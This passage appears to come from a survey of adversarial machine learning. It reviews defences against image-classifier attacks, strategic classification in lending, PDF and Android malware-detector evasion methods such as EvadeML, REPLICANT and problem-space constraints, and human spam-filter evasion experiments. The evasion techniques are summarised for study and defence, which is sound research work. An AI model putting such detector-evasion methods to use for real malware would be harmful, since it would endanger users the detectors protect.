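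| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Mixture of simulated attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Offline purifier | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Online purifier | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The mixture does not reduce accuracy on clean images. The online purifier is 11 points more accurate than the mixture under the 50-step attack and 8 points less accurate on clean images, so its average accuracy is higher only if attackers alter more than about 42% of images. It is also slow, taking 2,470 milliseconds per image against 1.6 for the ordinary network. The mixture roughly doubles training time but does not slow classification.

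The 14% for adversarial training is weak evidence about the method, because Arce and colleagues trained this baseline on a mix of clean images and one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues had already found that this prepares a model poorly for stronger attacks. The baseline was only 44% accurate even under a one-step attack. A fair comparison would use a baseline trained on multi-step attacks.

The same weakness appears when the networks predict numbers. On a dataset of California house prices, the typical error under the 50-step attack was 0.43 with no defence, 0.52 with the mixture and 1.69 with adversarial training. On data about wine quality and the energy efficiency of buildings, however, the mixture greatly reduced errors under attack.

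Uncertainty about the attacker seems to explain little of the improvement on MNIST. The mixture contains no multi-step attacks. It adds only noise 40% of the time, and otherwise takes one step of length 1, guided by one of three losses, and then adds noise. Adding noise to one-step attacks already gives 67% accuracy under the 50-step attack, and the further 3 points from the mixture are within the variation between test runs. The comparison includes no network trained on noise alone, so it cannot separate the effect of forecasting attacks from the effect of noise.

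Accuracy also overstates how well the purifier performs. Arce and colleagues report the average of −log(probability given to the correct digit), for which lower is better. Giving every digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30. The online purifier scores 3.46 on clean images and 4.10 under the 50-step attack, and the mixture scores 0.22 and 2.88. Under attack, both therefore score worse than if they had given every digit the same probability. This matters to any defender for whom some errors are worse than others.

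### Whether the attacks were strong enough

A fair test of these defences needs adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defence being tested. Arce and colleagues used four attacks, none of them designed for the purifiers: one-step PGD, 50-step PGD, an attack that makes the network uncertain, and PGD⁺, which Feng and colleagues designed for Bayesian networks. PGD⁺ was a mild test of accuracy because it uses half its steps to raise uncertainty, and it left the undefended network 53% accurate.

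The purifier compares each image with a random sample of training images, 100 by default. An adaptive attack would average its gradients over many such samples and push the image towards training images of another digit. The purifier might well withstand this, because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar known examples, and small changes may not make a 3 resemble the stored 8s. But without a test of this attack, 81% is only an upper limit on the purifier's accuracy against the strongest attack of this size.

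An earlier Bayesian defence gives reason for caution. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) re-examined an adversarially trained Bayesian network that had seemed more robust than an ordinary network with the same training. The original attack had not allowed for the randomness of the weights. Under an attack that did, the Bayesian network had no significant advantage, and it was weaker against large alterations. However, a Bayesian network trained against the improved attack was more robust than either of the others.

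Feng and colleagues found errors in the published code behind several claims that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks without special training, and the apparent robustness disappeared once they corrected the errors. Robustness had seemed plausible because these networks can be uncertain about inputs unlike their training data, and altered images might be such inputs. Feng and colleagues then trained Bayesian neural networks in four ways, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes closest to the true posterior, and simple PGD attacks succeeded against all of them.

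They advise testers to attack the average prediction by computing the gradient of its loss. Some earlier tests computed a separate loss for each set of weights and averaged the gradients, which makes the attack weaker for the usual losses.

The failure makes sense because the posterior represents uncertainty about the weights that comes from limited data, and does not account for what an attacker might do. An alteration that fools most of the plausible networks also fools their average, just as a single alteration can defeat every classifier in a random mix. Any protection therefore has to come from the model of the attacker.

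### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Attackers can also target a Bayesian model's uncertainty, as well as its predictions. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops two kinds of attack. One moves a single prediction, such as an average, towards a value the attacker wants. The other changes the whole predictive distribution, including how confident the model appears. Both need only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so they work even when the posterior has no closed form.

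They tried this on a Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST digits. Such a network should be confident about digits and uncertain about pictures of letters, so the defender could set the letters aside. Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, a quarter of the limit in the tests of defences, raised the network's uncertainty about digits and lowered its uncertainty about letters until the two levels were nearly indistinguishable. Raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. A defender who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers could therefore send them a large number of ordinary cases and miss some of the unusual ones.

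In another example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a model to predict wine quality. An alteration of length 0.7 to the true measurements raised the model's estimate of the probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%.

The winery does not need to know the model exactly. In a related test, it wanted to raise the estimated value of a bottle from about 1.4 to 3, with alterations of length up to 0.5. An attacker who had the training data but assumed the wrong network design did almost as well as one who knew everything. The other attackers knew less about the data:

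| What the attacker lacked | Typical distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The four least useful of 11 features | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most useful of 11 features | 1.36 |

Keeping the most informative features out of the attacker's reach therefore gives a good deal more protection here than hiding the network's design, which helps little.

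## Scoring rules that applicants try to game

The winery that reports slightly false measurements to get a better rating is more like a loan applicant than a spammer, because a winery with excellent wine would want a better rating just as much. Strategic classification is the study of such cases, in which people of every class, including the deserving, may change their features to get a favourable result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model. Its example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

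### A published rule and a known cost

The decision maker publishes a rule f that gives each set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each person sees the rule and picks the new features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is a cost function that both sides know. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so people change their features only if they can get accepted for less than that. The decision maker wants each decision to match the person's true class, which the change does not affect. The order of moves is the same as in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game.

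The main result concerns costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price g(x), such as the price of the books in a household. Moving from x to x′ costs the difference in price, or nothing if x′ is cheaper. Anyone who needs to change moves to the cheapest features the rule accepts. The rule therefore accepts exactly those people whose original price is more than that cheapest price minus 2, whatever else it takes into account. The decision maker loses nothing by using a threshold on g instead. To find the best threshold, the decision maker takes a sample of people whose true class is known, tries each threshold and counts the errors that remain after everyone has responded.

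Learning a good rule is fast even when the true classes follow a pattern that would otherwise be very hard to learn, because people's responses erase the detail. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of rules, is at most 2 once people respond, no matter how complex the original rules were. However, a feature that people can change without effort or expense becomes useless, even if it used to predict well.

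Other costs can make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard for costs that behave like distances. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn once people respond, no matter how many examples are available.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They chose 15 features and used their judgement to assign each a cost for the spammer to change it. For example, they set the cost of removing a web link at 1 per unit and the cost of adding words at only 0.1. Their rule was more accurate than a linear SVM even when spammers changed little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. However, they produced the "true" costs in these tests by varying their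 own guesses.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the set-up on balanced data, where guessing is 50% accurate. A rule that did not account for gaming fell from 81% accuracy to about 54% when people responded to it. A new training method could bring accuracy back to about 80% if it correctly predicted those responses.

### A lender raises the bar

Suppose a lender approves applicants with credit scores of 600 or more. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point costs 0.02, so applicants will add up to 50 points to reach 600, assuming they still do so when they would exactly break even. Suppose also that original scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700, and that applicants would repay if and only if they started at 600 or above.

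With the cutoff at 600, everyone who starts between 550 and 600 buys enough points to pass, and a quarter of all decisions are wrong. If the lender raises the cutoff to 650, only applicants who start at 600 or above can afford to reach it, and every decision is correct. But creditworthy applicants between 600 and 650 must now pay for an approval they used to get for free. An applicant at 620 pays 0.60, and one at 600 pays the full value of the loan.

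Applicants spend the same total amount whether the cutoff is 600 or 650, and none of it goes to the lender. The money comes from people who would default when the cutoff is 600, and from people who would repay when it is 650.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this expense the social burden. They define it as the average cost deserving people would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they choose to bear it.

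| Bar | Accuracy after applicants respond | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75% | 0 |
| 625 | 87.5% | 0.06 |
| 650 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 675 | 87.5% | 0.56 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a better chance of a good outcome always takes more effort to reach and a worse one takes none. Any rule that is more accurate after people respond than the best rule for honest data then also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg solution, here 650, has the highest burden of all the bars worth considering. A lender who cares about applicants might prefer 625, which gives half the gain in accuracy with a quarter of the burden. It is also the lowest bar that can be a Nash equilibrium in this example, since exactly half of the applicants who bunch there are creditworthy and the lender is just willing to approve them.

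The burden can also fall unequally. If each point costs one group 0.04, its burden at a bar of 650 is 0.50 instead of 0.25. Its members will raise their scores by at most 25 points, so the lender also turns away creditworthy members who start between 600 and 625. Milli and colleagues show that raising the bar widens the gap in burden between groups when one group faces higher costs. Under a mild condition on costs, the gap also widens when one group's deserving members start with lower scores. They found this difference in starting scores in 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The data do not show what it costs to raise a score, so the size of the gap in burden depends on an assumed cost per point.

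*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that approving the same share of deserving people in each group can still leave the groups with very different burdens, since the people refused in one group may be much further from the approval threshold.

### Gaming and real improvement

In the lender example, extra points do not affect whether the applicant will repay. Opening several credit cards to raise a score may not affect repayment either, but paying off debt may make it more likely. Similarly, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that an exam may lead students to study and learn something useful.

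Suppose every point an applicant gains reflects real improvement, so that anyone who reaches 600 will repay. The lender should then leave the bar at 600. Everyone who starts at 550 or above becomes or remains creditworthy, and 75% of applicants get loans they repay. At 650, those who start below 600 can't gain enough points to reach the bar and don't try, so only 50% get loans. Both bars are 100% accurate, so a lender who looks only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

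A lender who can tell the two kinds of change apart can also deter gaming with the risk of an audit, as *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes. Suppose the lender keeps the bar at 600 and audits one approved applicant in ten. Anyone caught with points that reflect no real improvement loses the loan and pays a penalty worth 9. The expected loss from gaming is 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1, which cancels the gain from approval, so nobody games the score and creditworthy applicants lose nothing. This assumes that audits never mistake improvement for gaming.

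### How applicants differ from attackers

Spam models usually assume that only spammers alter their messages, but when a lender changes its cutoff for approving loans, creditworthy applicants change their scores too. This can help the lender. A stricter spam filter blocks more innocent mail, whereas creditworthy applicants can spend money or effort to raise their scores above a higher cutoff.

Applicants are also self-interested, not hostile. The worst-case attacker assumed for image classifiers would lower a good applicant's score to cause an error, which no applicant would do to themselves. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum games because a good student and a good college both gain from an admission.

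Applicants can see the scoring rule because the decision maker chooses to disclose it or the law requires it. Björkegren and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Security researchers also often assume that the attacker knows the classifier, but they do so as a precaution. The assumption that the decision maker knows everyone's costs is no easier to defend here than in spam filtering.

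### Applicants who cannot see the rule

Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret, and applicants try to work them out from friends' experiences or advice online. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender who raises the approval threshold to allow for gaming but keeps the new threshold secret. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to an estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they know the rule.

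Applicants' small mistakes about the bar can lead to many wrong decisions. Suppose the bar is 650 but applicants think it is 640. The two rules give different results only for scores between 640 and 650, and 5% of applicants start in that range. But creditworthy applicants who start between 600 and 640 raise their scores to exactly 640, so the lender refuses them along with those who start between 640 and 650. A quarter of all decisions are wrong, so the price of opacity is 25 percentage points. If applicants think the bar is 660, the price of opacity is only 5 points, because only those who start between 600 and 610 wrongly give up.

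Opacity can occasionally help the lender by causing undeserving applicants to fail. Ghalme and colleagues prove that opacity must hurt the lender if the share of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule is more than twice the lender's error rate with a public rule. In both cases above, that error rate is zero.

They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a US site where people lend to each other. The price of opacity was about 9% when each applicant had seen only a few other results, and still about 4% when each had seen 4,096. The simulation used Prosper's real social network, and applicants with few connections did worse. One applicant would have been approved on her true features, but she misjudged the rule because nearly all her contacts had been refused. She changed her features and was refused. The simulation judged decisions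 against Prosper's own risk ratings, not against whether loans were repaid.

### Costs that the lender does not know

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that any error about costs can make a rule useless in the worst case. For any two different costs of the type they study, they construct a population that has a perfect rule for each cost, but in which every rule that is perfect under one cost is no better than a coin toss under the other. Such a population is unlikely in practice, but even with ordinary bell-shaped data, small errors about the features that are least costly to change can do great harm, especially when there are many features.

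Assuming that gaming is very cheap might seem the safe choice, but deserving people also have to pay. Suppose the lender knows only that a point costs between 0.01 and 0.05:

| Bar | Accuracy if a point costs 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 (right for 0.02) | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| 660 | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| 700 (right for 0.01) | 100% | 75% | 60% |

The cautious bar of 700 has the worst result in the table, because at a cost of 0.05 per point most creditworthy applicants can't reach it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend the rule with the best worst-case result over all plausible costs, here a bar of 660. A lender using adversarial risk analysis would instead assign probabilities to the costs, and would choose 650 if a cost of 0.02 were by far the most likely.

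For rules with many features, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method uses the fact that the cost affects a linear rule only through one number, the most that the cost lets anyone raise their score. The algorithm searches for the value of this number that does the most damage, adjusts the weights to reduce that damage, and repeats. A penalty based on the same number makes the problem convex, so the algorithm does not get stuck in a poor local solution. They have in mind decisions such as financial regulation, where the decision maker can't try out several rules and watch how people respond.

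### A field experiment in Kenya

A decision maker who can run trials can measure how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app that imitated Kenyan lending apps, which score borrowers by how they use their phones, and recruited 1,557 people to install it. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Each extra cent of reward per text led to about 25 more texts a week, whereas an extra cent per person called during working hours led to 0.5 more people called. Incoming calls and texts were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. Gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th, which supports Milli and colleagues' concern that some people find it harder than others to game a score.

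The researchers then used these costs to design linear scoring rules. If costs grow with the square of the change, a rule with weights β shifts a person's behaviour from x to x + C⁻¹β, where C is the matrix of costs. The best rule therefore minimises the average of

[y − β₀ − βᵀ(x + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the quantity to predict and β₀ is a constant. It puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to change.

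In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use led it to classify them as, for example, having a high income. Revealing the rule reduced performance by 23% on average for standard methods and by about 8% for the new rules. This is strong evidence that measured costs are useful, because people were responding to real payments. But the rules were weak predictors to begin with. In the researchers' basic model, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

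Secrecy gave the decision maker some protection in Kenya but hurt the lender in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, probably because the two had different expectations of applicants. Ghalme and colleagues' lender had raised its threshold, expecting good applicants to meet it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports that people in Kenya who could not see the rule often failed even to change their behaviour in the right direction. A secret rule that makes no allowance for gaming can still work when applicants are this confused, for as long as it stays secret, but one with a raised threshold rejects good applicants from the start.

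Measuring costs this way took a custom app and months of payments, which few institutions could afford. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe that decision makers in fields such as health care can often make only coarse changes to an existing system. They develop a method for choosing which features to keep and how strongly to restrain the weights, given that people will respond to the scoring rule.

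### Applicants who respond badly

Even people who can see the rule may not find the best response. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. Participants saw a chart showing how much each part of the application counted and had ten hours to divide among the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points and each further hour by 1 point.

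| Parts of the application | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|
| Two, with similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four, with similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two, with unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four, with unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, participants spent too little time on the most important part. They fell short by about two hours on average with two parts and four hours with four. They earned nothing extra for a good answer, so people with their own applications at stake might do better.

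Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a decision maker can be worse off when people are bad at gaming, even if the decision maker knows about their mistakes, because qualified people may miss the acceptance threshold more often than unqualified ones.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) define over-defence as guarding against gaming that never happens, and so rejecting deserving people. They attribute much of it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which makes people give up on changes that would have benefited them. The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when people overestimate small chances or fear rejection so much that they change more than the rule allows for. The paper's training method includes these biases when predicting how people will respond to a rule.

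Over-defence matters a great deal to the lender in the example. If a share s of applicants never buy points, a bar of 600 misclassifies 25(1 − s)% of applicants and a bar of 650 misclassifies 25s%. The higher bar is therefore more accurate only if more than half of applicants respond as the model predicts.

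## PDF malware detectors and attacks that must produce a working file

A malware author who wants to get past a detector has to change a real file, but in most models of attackers, the attacker can directly change the numbers that the classifier reads. Security researchers call those numbers the feature space, and the files, emails and programs behind them the problem space. A defence built against changes in the feature space might not stop attackers who have to edit files. PDF malware is a good test case because researchers can edit real PDFs automatically and run them to see whether they still do harm.

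### Why most feature changes correspond to no working file

A PDF consists mostly of objects, some of which may contain JavaScript code, that refer to one another in a tree-like structure. Some detectors record whether each of several thousand paths through this tree is present (1) or absent (0). An attacker modeled in feature space can set each of these values freely. Many of the resulting combinations could not come from any real file, because a path cannot exist without the objects along it. Others describe a file that has lost its malicious code and is harmless.

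*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), describes the difficulty in general terms. Let φ be the procedure that computes features from an object such as a file. For software, φ usually has no inverse and no gradient, so an attacker who knows which features to change still has to search for an edit that changes them. Real edits also have side effects. If a file z has features x, and the attacker makes an edit T to change them by δ, the result is usually

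φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for changes that the attacker did not want but needed to keep the file working. Inserting a function call into an app, for example, also means inserting valid parameters and the code that the call depends on, all of which have features of their own. These extra features can make the app look more or less malicious, and the same insertion can have different side effects in different apps.

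Images mostly don't have this problem, because an attacker can set each pixel separately and any set of permitted pixel values is a valid image. This is one reason norm-bounded attacks suit images better than files.

### A game with yes-or-no features

The defence in the main PDF experiment, retraining on simulated attacks, came out of research on spam. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) set up a Stackelberg game in which every feature is 0 or 1. Brückner and Scheffer's version had needed features that could take any value. As in Lowd and Meek's model, each sender has an ideal message, here a spam message x_A from the training data, and looks for the cheapest version x′ that the filter delivers:

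minimise c(x′, x_A) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0,

where c is the cost of the changes and f is the filter's score, which is positive for spam. If even the cheapest disguise exceeds the sender's budget, the sender keeps x_A. In a second version of the model, the sender also gains from looking more innocent than necessary. The defender chooses the filter's weights w to minimise

loss on innocent mail + loss on spam after the senders' changes + λ‖w‖₁,

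where the last term favours filters that use few words.

For linear filters, this becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. There are too many possible disguises to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the best filter against them, works out how senders would evade that filter, adds those disguises and repeats. It also groups the spam into 100 clusters and treats each cluster as one sender. Even so, it can handle only a few dozen features.

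An earlier paper by the same authors, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, used this game to study spammers who replace words with synonyms or misspellings. Most cost functions count removing "money" and adding "cash" as two separate changes, although the swap hardly affects the message. Substitution also makes it risky to build a filter on a small number of words. Designers often drop less informative words to avoid overfitting, but a spammer can use any dropped word as a substitute. In tests on Enron email with four types of classifier, the best number of words was generally higher when spammers adapted. On both Enron and Ling-Spam, the game-based filter made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM and Brückner and Scheffer's linear and logistic filters, but the simulated spammers behaved as the game-based filter assumed.

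The retraining variant works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each malicious example, find the attacker's best disguise against this classifier.
3. Add any new disguises to the training data, labelled as malicious, and keep the originals.
4. Retrain, and repeat until no new disguises appear.

When the procedure stops, the training data include every attacker's best response to the final classifier. The training loss therefore includes the loss from those responses and from the other malicious examples. It is at least the smallest loss achievable under attack, so Li and Vorobeychik describe retraining as minimising an upper bound on that loss. The guarantee holds only if step 2 finds the attacker's best disguise. They search for it by changing one feature at a time from several random starting points, and usually find it after a few restarts.

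The bound can be loose, as it is for the two-word filter. If spammers lose almost nothing by inserting words, the first round adds to the training data a copy of every spam message that lacked "meeting", with the word inserted. The retrained filter then flags everything except messages with only "meeting", and the procedure stops because spammers have no new disguises. This filter is 72% accurate once spammers respond, while the best fixed rule, which flags "prize", is 80% accurate. The added copies make spam outweigh innocent mail, so the filter blocks too much innocent mail.

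*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) compared retraining with the exact solution on Enron email with 30 features, and found retraining nearly as good and much faster. Retraining usually stopped within 5 to 20 rounds and could handle 2,000 features. Retrained versions of logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network stayed accurate even when the attacker's cost function penalized changes very lightly, and were never significantly worse on unaltered email. Retraining also worked when the defender assumed the wrong cost function. However, nearly all these attackers were simulations that edited word values, and none had to write an email that anyone would read.

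### Four PDF detectors under attack

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether this kind of retraining protects against attacks on real files. They used four detectors, all SVMs. SL2013 records the presence or absence of 6,087 structural paths, and its successor Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, leaving 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which reads 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the actual values, and PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

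The main attack, EvadeML, deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each new version in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to check that the file still behaves maliciously. It also receives the detector's score for each version and makes further changes to the most promising ones.

Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors in two ways. One used a simulated attacker who edits features directly and is penalized for the squared distance of the change. The other used EvadeML on 40 malicious files, which assumes that the defender knows exactly which attack is coming. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the share that failed to get past each detector. In the last column, the simulated attacker is also restricted in a way explained below.

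| Detector | No retraining | Retrained in feature space | Retrained on real files | Feature space, restricted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | 96% | – |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Retraining in feature space left SL2013 and Hidost vulnerable to about a third of the attacks, while retraining on real files protected them much better. For PDFRate-R, feature-space retraining worked as well as retraining on real files. PDFRate-B needed no retraining, even though it differs from PDFRate-R only in ignoring the size of each value. This is probably because an attacker can easily change how many times a keyword occurs, but often cannot remove it completely without breaking the malicious code.

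Accuracy on unaltered files hardly seems to change when judged by AUC alone, which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. The AUC was above 99.9% for all four original detectors and after retraining on real files. After ordinary retraining in feature space, it was about 99.9% for PDFRate-B, above 99% for SL2013 and Hidost, and just under 99% for PDFRate-R. But Hidost caught markedly fewer malicious files when the false-alarm rate had to stay below 1%. Performance at very low false-alarm rates matters most, because a mail provider that scans a million harmless PDFs a day would block 10,000 of them at a rate of 1%.

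### Features that malicious files cannot lose

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change on its own without destroying the file's malicious behaviour. To find these features, Tong and colleagues deleted the objects in each malicious file one at a time and ran the resulting file in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they tried replacing the object with one from a harmless file. If the replacement also stopped the behaviour, the feature counted as conserved for that file. They then combined the results across files and dropped any feature that was inessential in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

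This left eight features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Most involve JavaScript, but some, such as the path to a document's pages, are ordinary parts of a PDF. Standard statistical selection does not find the conserved features reliably, because it selects features that differ between malicious and harmless files, and a malicious file may need features that harmless files have too. When it selected eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and it had to select 510 to include all eight conserved features.

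A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files and flagged 4% of harmless ones. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features in the detector and barred the simulated attacker from changing the conserved ones. Retraining against this restricted attacker stopped 87% of attacks on SL2013 and all attacks on Hidost. The AUC was more than 99.9% for SL2013 and about 99.8% for Hidost.

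Restricting the simulated attacker produces a stronger detector. An unrestricted attacker can delete the code that makes a file dangerous, so retraining against it probably teaches the detector to treat harmless-looking files as malicious and to give less weight to the marks of real malicious code. Choosing the restrictions by intuition is risky, however. When Tong and colleagues protected only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013 stopped every attack but Hidost stopped only 53%.

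Detectors retrained against the restricted attacker also resisted other attacks better. MalGAN, for example, uses a neural network to add features found in harmless files. It always evaded most of the detectors trained to resist EvadeML, but never those retrained against the restricted attacker. This comparison is less realistic than the main test because MalGAN produced lists of features rather than actual PDFs. Another attack exploited a flaw in the software that extracts PDFRate's features. It always evaded a detector that used only the conserved features, but the version of PDFRate-B retrained with all its features stopped 98% of attempts. Training a detector on a single real attack, even a strong one, can therefore leave it vulnerable to others.

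Tests of PDF malware detectors still mix feature-space attacks with attacks on real files. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) evaluates a detector based on a language model against three feature-space attacks, which it calls less realistic, and one real-file attack that hides malicious code in harmless documents. With enough pre-training data, all three versions of the detector caught the altered files. However, the real-file attack isn't tailored to the detector, so an adaptive attack might do better.

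### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues define a problem-space attack as a search for a sequence of edits that makes the classifier give the wrong label, subject to four constraints:

- **Available edits.** The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. Some attackers can add code but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved behaviour.** The altered object must still do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers check this with a set of tests.
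- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Resistance to preprocessing.** The changes must survive routine steps such as compressing an image or removing redundant code.

They prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack also exists within the limits on feature changes. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with some valid edit, which is roughly true of images but not of software. A defender who could rule out every feature-space attack would therefore be safe from real ones, as long as the model permits every feature change that real edits can make. The simulated attacker in the first PDF test was too restrained in one respect, because it was penalized for every change, while a real attacker can insert many harmless objects with almost no effort. Lowering that penalty made SL2013 slightly more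 robust but noticeably less accurate on ordinary files.

Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack on Android malware detectors that satisfies all four constraints. It copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones so that the added code never runs. They tested it on Drebin, a linear SVM, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. Both detectors were trained on two thirds of a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the rest were used for testing. The attacker knew everything about both detectors. Apart from apps that the editing software failed to process, every malicious app got past both, usually after a few minutes of computation. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but it caught only 69% of unaltered malware, compared with 90% for Drebin.

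### Robustness as malware changes

The Android experiment split old and new apps at random between training and testing, which removes the effect of malware changing over time. Real detectors need frequent updates to keep up with new malware, and an update can undo their protection against evasion.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a Windows malware detector that adapts each month using a few labelled new samples. Over five monthly updates, a PGD attack on the detector's features succeeded every time, while MalGuise, which edits real programs without changing what they do, succeeded 13% of the time. Retraining reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other. The PGD results therefore greatly overstated the danger from MalGuise. The PGD attack was not required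 to leave conserved features unchanged, a restriction that might have narrowed the gap, as it did for PDFs.

Attacks on real programs have also become more effective. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose which edits to make and when to test the result. The attacker sees only whether the detector labels an app malicious, yet it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven Android detectors. Earlier attacks did worse with the same set of edits, so the improvement came from better choices.

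The new attack can also be used to defend detectors. After adversarial training on a version with full access to the detector, both that version and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues succeeded less than 17% of the time. Detectors trained on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one.

McFadden and colleagues also tested how well hardened detectors work as malware changes. Without updates, the detectors became less accurate. Active learning, in which experts label the most informative new apps and the detector retrains on them, restored the lost accuracy but made the detectors easier to evade. With a version of active learning designed to preserve robustness, the detectors stayed as accurate over time as with ordinary active learning and kept the protection that adversarial training had given them.

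Adversarial training also protects less well against edits the defender did not prepare for. The more additional edits McFadden and colleagues gave attackers, the weaker the protection became.

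## Phishing pages and email evasion: what human attackers do

Most of the attackers in these experiments are programs that search for the best alteration. People who send spam or build phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, may behave differently. Researchers have studied human attackers by paying people to beat a spam filter, by examining phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying, and by asking practitioners what they have seen.

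### Paying people to get past a filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, because they had no practical way to recruit enough spammers. In each task, a participant got one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it passed a hidden filter but stayed close to the original. Participants completed 482 tasks, at most two each. The filter was a naive Bayes model that used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate on ordinary mail.

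After each attempt, participants learned whether the message had got through. A blocked message scored 0 and a delivered one scored 100 × e^(−1.5c), where c rose with the number of filter words added or removed. Participants earned $1 to $5, depending on their best score. In about half of the tasks, chosen at random, they could replace a word with a synonym, or change one or two of its characters, without raising c. In some tasks the filter reversed each decision with 10% probability. Participants knew neither the scoring formula nor whether the filter was noisy.

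The filter blocked 77% of attempts without noise and 82% with it. The noise hindered participants more than this difference suggests, because the random reversals let through more messages than they stopped. Given the 82% figure, the plain filter must have been set to block about 90% of the messages sent to the noisy one. On this estimate, about half of the messages that got past the noisy filter did so only because the noise reversed a decision to block them.

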